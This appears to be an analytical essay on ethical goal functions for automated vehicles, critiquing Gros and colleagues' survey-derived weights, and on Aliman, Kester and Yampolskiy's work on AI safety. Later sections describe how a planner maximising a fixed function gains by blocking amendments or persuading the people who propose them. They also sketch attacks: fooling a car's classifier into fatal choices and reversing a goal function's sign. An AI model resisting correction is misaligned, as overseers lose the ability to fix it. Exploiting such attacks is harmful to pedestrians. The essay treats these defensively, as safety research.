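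That doesn't rule out goal functions for learned systems. Engineers could use the function as a reward during training, but the network would then absorb the function's weights, and any amendment would require more training and new tests. It would be better to let the network propose several manoeuvres and predict the result of each, and have a separate program score the predictions with the goal function. Those predictions would still have to be translated into the function's terms, such as a pedestrian's age and degree of fault, probably by a learned classifier. Its mistakes would affect the scores as much as the legislature's weights.

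Regulators could also leave the car's design alone and use the function to test the car, scoring its behaviour in simulated scenes. Gros and co-authors mention using explicit criteria to select training data and to evaluate a trained car. Testing gives less control than building the function into the car, because it covers only the scenes that the testers include, but it works with the cars that companies are already building.

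### Which features matter

Society needs a list of features before anyone can estimate weights. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) developed a way to draw one up in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*. They criticise the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a car should kill, because its results are hard to interpret. People who spare a child may think children are less able to get out of the way, or may believe in "fair innings", the idea that everyone deserves a certain span of life.

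Gros and colleagues took their starting list of attributes from medical ethics, since a doctor with one dose and two patients faces a similar choice. They tested eleven instances, such as a pedestrian's profession or disability, which represented ten broader attributes. Each instance appeared in a critical scene, where someone's life was at stake, and in an everyday one. In one critical scene, an empty car's brakes fail in front of a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking. The 100 participants, all under 35 and recruited on campus, rated the relevance of every attribute from 1 to 5 and explained their answers.

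The scores for four attributes shifted clearly between the two kinds of scene. Physical harm scored 3.91 in everyday scenes and 4.61 in critical ones, while psychological harm rose from 2.81 to 3.69. The score for the legality of the car's action fell from 3.07 to 2.42, and the score for damage to the car fell from 3.80 to 2.01. Social status came last in both. About half the participants thought the list was incomplete, and Gros and colleagues added environmental harm and energy efficiency in response to their suggestions.

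The shifts suggest that one fixed set of weights won't suit every situation. But relevance ratings don't provide the weights themselves, because someone can find both legality and injury highly relevant without knowing how much of one to trade for the other.

### Text, pictures or film

That study used scenes on paper, although augmented utilitarianism gives a central role to the evaluator's emotional reaction. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Kester co-supervised, reports experiments with text, images and 3D video, in which immersive formats encouraged people to reason from outcomes.

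This is awkward for the 2019 proposal, because Aliman and Kester recommended immersion as a way to remove bias and designed their framework to stop machines from looking only at outcomes. If immersion pushes people towards outcomes, it may correct a mistake that readers make, since a written injury is easy to underrate, but it may also introduce a new one. A film shows the impact and the body clearly, but it can't easily show that the driver had right of way or that the victim had been pushed. The filmmaker also chooses the camera angle, and could choose one that deceives.

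No format is unbiased by default. For mild events, such as hard braking or a long delay, researchers could check which format best predicts how people feel when the event really happens. They can't do this for fatal crashes, but they could show the same people the same case in several formats, let them discuss the differences, and see which judgement they stand by. Researchers would then at least not have to assume that a more vivid format is more accurate. A cautious legislature might also want to know whether a weight changes with the format before writing it into law.

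### The first estimated function

In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published the first ethical goal function with weights from data. They used a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch campus, mostly students, and analysed the answers of 87 after attention checks. Each person made 24 choices between two actions by a car, with the option of choosing neither. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the manoeuvre and environmental harm. Each attribute had four levels. The survey used text because six attributes are hard to convey clearly in a picture.

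The statistical model, a multinomial logit, gives each level a weight and adds the weights up to a score U. Between two options, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(U(B) − U(A)))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. Gros and colleagues estimated one set of weights for critical cases (severe injury or death) and another for non-critical ones (minor injury or none). The complete function, G, then works in two stages:

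- If one option is critical and the other is not, G picks the non-critical one, whatever else is true of them.
- If both are in the same group, G picks the one with the higher score under that group's weights.

The experiment didn't test the first stage. Every choice offered either two critical options or two non-critical ones, because Gros and colleagues expected severe harm to outweigh everything else. The harm-first rule came from their pilot study. It is plausible for a choice between a certain death and a certain bruise, but real cars face uncertain outcomes, and the rule doesn't specify how likely a severe injury must be before a case counts as critical. It also doesn't account for how many people get hurt, which none of the attributes record. Reed and colleagues had warned that a function reserved for exceptional situations would need a definition of "exceptional" that nobody could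 supply. Gros and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their boundary between critical and non-critical cases.

The published weights show how much the score falls when one feature gets worse and the others stay the same:

| Change | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury to death | −1.15 | n/a |
| No injury to minor injury | n/a | −1.12 |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
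| Fully responsible victim to victim without responsibility | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Victim over 80 to child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legal manoeuvre to minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.60 |
| Legal manoeuvre to severe violation | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Minimal to high environmental harm | −0.60 | −0.66 |

In one hypothetical case, a car can either kill a person over 80 or severely injure a child. The older person is fully responsible for the danger, the death causes severe trauma, and the manoeuvre is legal. The child is blameless, and the injury causes moderate distress and requires a severe traffic violation. Environmental harm is minimal in both cases. The death scores −0.70 − 1.54 = −2.24, because the other weights are zero. The injury scores 0.45 − 0.99 − 1.89 − 1.30 − 1.87 = −5.60. G therefore selects the death, and the model predicts that about 97 per cent of people would do the same. Even without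 the traffic violation, the injury would score −3.73 and the death would still score higher.

Some participants said they would rather let someone over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong trauma, so the result isn't just a statistical accident. Another consequence of the weights is harder to defend. Suppose a car can turn a death into a severe injury by briefly crossing into a bus lane, all else equal. The death scores −0.70 and the injury scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the car stays in its lane and the person dies. In non-critical cases, under the same function, the car would run a red light to spare someone a minor injury, though the scores are close.

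This is close to the opposite of what Reed and colleagues wanted from a goal function. It also conflicts with people's stated views. In the earlier ratings, legality mattered less when lives were at stake. In the choice experiment, every participant said that physical harm should always count, but only 13 per cent said the same of legality.

### How far to trust the weights

The most likely explanation is that the critical weights are unreliable. Each participant's 24 choices came from a pool of 30, of which only 12 were critical, and the critical model has 23 parameters. Twelve questions yield only twelve independent comparisons between A and B, however many people answer them. The "neither" option adds some information, but people chose it only 3.4 per cent of the time. This is too little information to separate the effects of the attributes properly, and some of the weights are in an odd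 order. For example, a minor infraction is penalised more heavily than a moderate one, and harm to an adult under 50 more heavily than harm to a child.

Gros and colleagues found that many of the estimates were hard to separate. They dropped or merged some levels, leaving about 14 parameters in each model, and then tested how well the simpler models predicted choices. The weights in the table and the examples come from before this simplification, so they illustrate the method but are not suitable for use in a car. Adding critical questions would be an easy improvement, and probably more useful than adding participants.

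The simplified models predicted 63.8 per cent of choices correctly, against 50 per cent by chance. To test them, Gros and colleagues divided the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The sizes of the parts show that they divided up individual choices, not people, so the data used for the predictions included other answers from the same participants and to the same questions. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the function would predict new people's judgements about new dilemmas, which a car would need it to do.

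A score of 63.8 per cent is still respectable, given how much the participants disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Here it was 0.29, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. If both options were about equally popular overall, an alpha of 0.29 is roughly what results when 77 per cent of people side with the majority on each question. A function that gives everyone the same answer could then get at most about 77 per cent right, and 63.8 per cent is about halfway between chance, which is 50 per cent, and that maximum.

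### Whose preferences count

Gros and colleagues reply that such disagreement is a normal feature of ethics, not a measurement error, and that democracies work despite it. They aim to show patterns of agreement and disagreement so that designers can take them into account. Alpha measures how much people disagree, which other studies of this kind rarely report, but not who disagrees or about what. Fitting one set of weights to everybody hides these differences. Formula (2) requires each person's own weights and curves before anything is added up. The experiment skipped that step, partly because estimating individual differences takes more data.

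The method also resembles reward modelling, which Kester and his co-authors had rejected. As developers of language models commonly practise it, reward modelling uses the same logistic formula to fit a score to people's choices between two options. But Gros and colleagues use six named attributes instead of a neural network, so a member of parliament can read the weights and object to one of them. This advantage made it possible to find the fault in the bus-lane example by adding up a few published numbers, which nobody could have done with a network.

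In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a deeper objection to crowdsourced ethics. They argue that people who reasonably disagree with a controversial decision need a good reason to accept it, and that a survey doesn't provide one. Its results are not evidence that the majority is morally right, and they don't give the majority the political authority to bind the minority. Kester's scheme has an answer to the objection about authority, because the survey only advises and an elected legislature enacts the goal function. That answer would be weaker if the legislature simply copied the survey's weights, and the scheme has no comparable answer to the objection about moral evidence.

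None of the participants was over 54, and four in five were between 18 and 24. The age weight derived from their choices treated the death of someone over 80 as much less serious than that of a younger person. Many participants were uneasy about judging by age, and Gros and colleagues note that German law prohibits it. A larger and more varied sample would include older people's views, but they could still be outvoted. Protecting them would require a legal constraint on the function, regardless of the survey results.

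Gros and colleagues suggest looking for groups of like-minded people and estimating a separate function for each group. They also plan to use realistic simulations to show participants the function's decisions and the reasons for them, and to revise the function through the SOTEF loop. Separate functions would show a legislature what each group wants and how far apart the groups are. But a car at a crossing can follow only one function, so the legislature would still have to choose one or negotiate a compromise.

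## Misuse, error correction and the limits of a fixed goal

The traffic experiments assume that nobody wants the car to do harm. Much of Aliman and Kester's other work drops that assumption and treats AI safety as a security problem, in which an opponent studies the machine for ways to turn it against people. That approach also leads them to argue that no goal function is ever finished.

### Self-awareness as an engineering function

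In 2018 Aliman and Kester proposed "hybrid strategies" for a future AGI. One was to make the machine self-aware, by which they meant an ability that an engineer could build and test, and they made no claim about consciousness. The machine assesses how well its own parts and processes serve its goals, adapts its behaviour accordingly, and reports the assessment and the changes to specified people. For example, a drone with a failing camera would detect that it can no longer distinguish vehicles, turn back and report the reason to its operator.

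Such a machine is easier to inspect and recovers faster when something breaks. But it would pursue a bad goal as competently as a good one, and Aliman and Kester acknowledge that self-awareness doesn't solve the problem of choosing goals. They therefore argue that developers should also adopt a security mindset and expect attacks from the start. After deployment, an outside "red team" should keep trying to provoke unethical behaviour, for instance by putting the machine in unfamiliar situations or by tricking its developers into revealing weak points.

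Aliman and Kester also want to improve the people who choose the goals. Developers would train themselves out of known biases, and might later use brain stimulation or brain-computer links to think better. The AGI could also teach them through games with personal feedback. This suggestion is circular, because an AGI with slightly wrong goals would be training the people who are supposed to notice the error. Aliman and Kester require regular safety checks on the AGI when it is used for teaching, but these would help most if they were done by people it had not trained.

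### Attacks on a sound goal function

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system make a mistake, such as a sticker that causes a car to misread a road sign. An *ethical* adversarial example makes a machine act wrongly by human standards, even though its goal function is sound and nobody has tampered with it. *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020) lists such inputs among the attacks on deployed machines, alongside hacking and corrupted data.

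The weights that Gros and colleagues estimated for critical cases show how this could work. Suppose a car must either kill one blameless pedestrian or severely injure another. Death carries a penalty 1.15 points higher than severe injury, so the car should choose the injury. But if an attacker fools the car's classifier into labelling the first pedestrian as fully responsible for the danger, the 1.89-point penalty for harming someone blameless applies only to the injury. That outweighs the 1.15-point difference, so the car kills the first pedestrian, even though the weights are still those the legislature enacted.

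Someone who can change the goal function itself needs less ingenuity. Aliman and colleagues point out that reversing the function's sign is sometimes enough. A planner that maximises −U ranks actions in the opposite order from one that maximises U, so if the function records in detail what people abhor, the planner would favour those actions.

Kester's scheme helps attackers somewhat, because the legislature publishes the function and amends it regularly. Secrecy would defeat the democratic purpose and wouldn't stop an insider. Protecting the copy inside the machine and the channel that delivers amendments makes more sense. A machine could reject any function without the legislature's digital signature, and run a few test scenes after each update to catch a reversed sign. These precautions don't protect against someone who builds a harmful machine from scratch.

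### Accidents and deliberate harm

That possibility is the main concern of *Error-Correction for AI Safety*. Extending a scheme of Yampolskiy's, Aliman and colleagues sort the risks of present-day AI by cause and timing:

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A criminal builds hazardous software or an armed drone | An attacker hacks the machine or feeds it adversarial examples |
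| By mistake | A developer specifies the wrong goal or overlooks a side effect | The machine misinterprets a command or causes an accident |

Two smaller categories cover AI of unknown origin and chance events, such as a flipped bit in a computer's memory.

Aliman and colleagues agree with Yampolskiy that malicious design is the most important problem in AI safety, and they call it drastically understudied. A malicious designer knows the system thoroughly and chooses its target, whereas accidental harm is untargeted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that a superintelligent system working on a global scale might be given an inappropriate objective by mistake. Aliman and colleagues find it more pressing that someone might deliberately give the same system a harmful one.

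The distinction also affects blame. People who see serious harm tend to look for an agent who intended it, and Aliman and colleagues worry that they will wrongly blame the machine. By the researchers' definition, present AI can't betray anyone. If a system behaves well until deployment and then turns harmful, its designers made a mistake, even if the behaviour looks treacherous. This keeps responsibility with people, but it doesn't make the behaviour easier to detect, and a developer reassured by the definition might not test for it. The categories also overlap in practice, because attackers often exploit developers' mistakes.

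### Incidents that could have been worse

In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) propose two methods for public bodies that track AI's effects. Retrospective descriptive analysis involves collecting past incidents and sorting them by cause and timing. Retrospective counterfactual risk analysis, which they adapt from research on hazards such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks, involves examining how those incidents could plausibly have turned out worse.

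They tried both on incidents from 2018 to 2020, which they found through web searches and grouped into fifteen clusters. They rated harm from 1 to 5, where 4 meant lethal and 5 meant a threat to humanity's existence, and kept an incident only if they could think of a plausible version that scored at least 4. This left eight clusters. A separate team then wrote scenarios for each cluster without seeing the first team's ideas, and added any that the first team had missed.

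One of the eight concerned AI used in conditions its designers had not foreseen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, facial recognition failed because people wore masks, and other systems did badly because their training data predated the disease. In a worse hypothetical version, a more aggressive pathogen leaves less time to react, and medical AI gives unreliable advice based on outdated or too little data. Aliman and colleagues conclude that good test results can become outdated. They recommend introducing AI in phases, as regulators do with vaccines, and keeping a human team ready to respond.

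The filter depends heavily on the imagination of whoever applies it. The first team discarded the cluster on algorithmic bias, although it included inaccurate medical diagnoses, which can kill. Letting the second team review the discarded cases would improve the method with little extra work. The method also doesn't estimate probability, so a regulator couldn't use it alone to decide which danger to spend money on first. Aliman and colleagues present it as preparation and warn against treating it as a forecast.

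### Immersive deception

In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020), Aliman and Kester examine the combination of virtual reality with deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, sound or video that pass for real. Their example is immersive journalism, which lets an audience experience a news event as if they were there, and which a propagandist could fake. Aliman and Kester call fake worlds built for malicious ends "immersive falsehood".

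The mere existence of deepfakes can cause harm. In Gabon, the false belief that an official video of the president was a deepfake contributed to a failed military coup. Aliman and colleagues call this "automated disconcertion", because doubt can keep spreading without anyone making another fake.

The main defence they propose is design fiction, in which participants invent an attack, as a story or a virtual scene, and spell out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. They then work out how to stop it, and repeat the exercise as the technology changes. Aliman and Kester don't expect a complete solution. *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* develops the idea further, using virtual reality to train people against deception. The Observatory paper also recommends teaching critical thinking, which it credits with helping Finland resist disinformation.

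Aliman and Kester (2020) argue in *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?* that such fakes will not end people's access to truth, because that access was never direct. People have always interpreted what they see through theories and conventions. For example, Pluto exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but people decide whether it counts as a planet. They also favour the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientific knowledge grows when people criticise explanations. On this view, further criticism can solve the problem of a fake observation.

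Criticism is a good answer to despair about science. It is less helpful when a crowd has to decide during a coup whether a video is real, because criticism takes time. An attacker could also target the goal function by tampering with the simulations in which citizens set their weights.

### Artificial stupidity or eternal creativity

The Observatory paper also compares two long-term directions for AI safety. "Artificial stupidity" means limiting a machine to human-level performance. Designers would restrict its memory, speed and capacity for self-improvement, and might build in human biases. Harmless versions already exist. Google's telephone assistant Duplex inserts "hmm" and "uh" into its speech, and video games weaken computer opponents so that people enjoy playing.

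Yampolskiy argued for artificial stupidity in earlier work. "Eternal creativity" comes from Aliman's doctoral research and related papers, including the one she wrote with Kester on error correction. On this view, attackers and accidents will always produce new problems, so people should use AI to help them get better at inventing solutions instead of making AI less capable. Aliman and colleagues leave open which approach will work, if either does.

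A ceiling on each machine's ability doesn't limit what many machines can do together. Many machines of human ability, working together, could far exceed any person, and Bostrom counts such a group as one form of superintelligence. The criminal designer who worries Aliman and Kester most would also ignore the ceiling. Eternal creativity is a better defence against that designer because it doesn't depend on everyone's restraint, but it also gives attackers better tools.

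The accompanying research programme, artificial creativity augmentation, covers both making people more creative by artificial means and making AI better at exploring. One approach to the second is active inference, in which a machine acts partly to reduce its uncertainty about its surroundings. For the counterfactual method, Aliman and colleagues suggest a simpler form of augmentation, pairing people who are good at precise, detailed reasoning with people who generate many different ideas. They don't measure whether the pairing produces better scenarios.

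### Whether a goal function can be final

Aliman and Kester argue that a goal function should stay open to revision, drawing on Popper's argument that no society can predict its own future knowledge. Anyone who could state next decade's discoveries would already have made them, and any of those discoveries may reveal a fault in the function.

This argument shows that nobody could have good grounds for declaring a goal function final, which is enough for Kester's purposes. It doesn't prove that every final function is unsafe, since one might happen to be right. The argument is stronger for a car or a weapon, which constantly meets new situations and opponents, than for a lift. A lift can do very little and its shaft stays the same, so its makers can leave its goal alone for decades.

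Aliman, Kester and colleagues (2019), in *Sustainable AI Safety?*, apply the point to international policy. They argue that nobody can guarantee lasting safety and that the international community's values may change, so governance should work as a corrective feedback loop. They say this requires two of the United Nations' development goals, education and strong institutions. Their emphasis on institutions still holds up. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that the gravest failure may be the erosion of people's ability to detect, contest and correct errors as AI-generated material fills their work. It proposes that safety reviews ask whether a system strengthens or weakens that ability.

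Correction also works only if the machine allows it, and a machine that maximises a fixed function has an incentive to resist. Suppose tomorrow's work would score 10 points under the present function, and the planner predicts that after an amendment the machine's work would score only 4 under that same function. Blocking the amendment then gains 6 points, if the blocking itself loses none. The planner in Kester's hybrid design could in principle make this calculation, because its causal model includes the machine itself.

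Aliman and colleagues regard dangerous subgoals of this kind as a design mistake, because developers must have given the machine the reasoning abilities behind them. Designers could forbid the planner to influence its own amendments, but a capable planner may find indirect routes, such as persuading the people who propose them. Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't permanently control a superintelligence because no safe design for one exists. If he is right, correction will fail when mistakes matter most. His argument concerns the worst case, and less capable systems may still be controllable. It would be sensible to test whether such a system accepts unwelcome amendments before making it more capable.

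### Whether new explanations mark a difference in kind

Aliman and Kester believe that goal functions can control present AI because all of it is what they call Type I. They divide all systems, natural or artificial, into Type I and Type II, and people are Type II. *Error-Correction for AI Safety* describes a Type II system as one that can work out what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what it might have done itself. The Observatory paper describes it as one that can consciously create and understand explanations, an ability that the physicist David Deutsch considers unique to humans so far. Every other system is Type I.

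Aliman and colleagues think that people can control a Type I machine, but that it will never understand human morality well enough to share it fully. They think a Type II machine might come to share human values, but that nobody could control it and it would deserve rights like those of humans. They call this trade-off between control and value alignment the "AI safety paradox".

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can create new knowledge, because a computer can check a proof. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations. This makes it hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already know. It also weakens Aliman and Kester's claim in *Moral programming* that present AI can't solve a moral problem by inventing an option nobody had listed, although the answer to a moral problem can't be checked the way a proof can.

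The proofs don't show that AI has become Type II. A proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving much insight into why it is true, which is what interests Deutsch. Some proofs do explain, however, by introducing an idea that people can use elsewhere. If a machine finds such a proof, the definition can exclude it only through the word "consciously", and we can't tell from a theorem whether its discoverer was conscious.

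*On the Creativity of AI Agents* finds that agents built on language models are creative when judged by their products, though not at the most sophisticated levels. It also finds that they lack important parts of the creative process and its personal and social side. The mathematical results have since made the reservation about products out of date, but they don't change the point about process.

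Aliman and colleagues' theory of human creativity makes it harder to defend the claim that people and programs differ in kind. They reject Popper's view that people vary ideas blindly and then select among them, and argue that the goal of the task usually guides the variation as well as the selection. A program that proposes promising steps towards a proof and discards those that fail works in a similar way. In *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, Aliman and Kester themselves note that scientists disagree about what present AI can know, and advise people to question their own assumptions before judging AI.

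Consciousness may matter less for safety than they suggest. Type II systems are supposed to escape control because nobody can predict the knowledge they will create. Nobody could have predicted the content of the new proofs either, but they did no harm, because a program that only writes proofs remains under control however surprising the proofs are. The danger arises when a machine can act on its discoveries before anyone has checked them. A legislature would overlook this danger if it classed such a machine as controllable because it isn't conscious.
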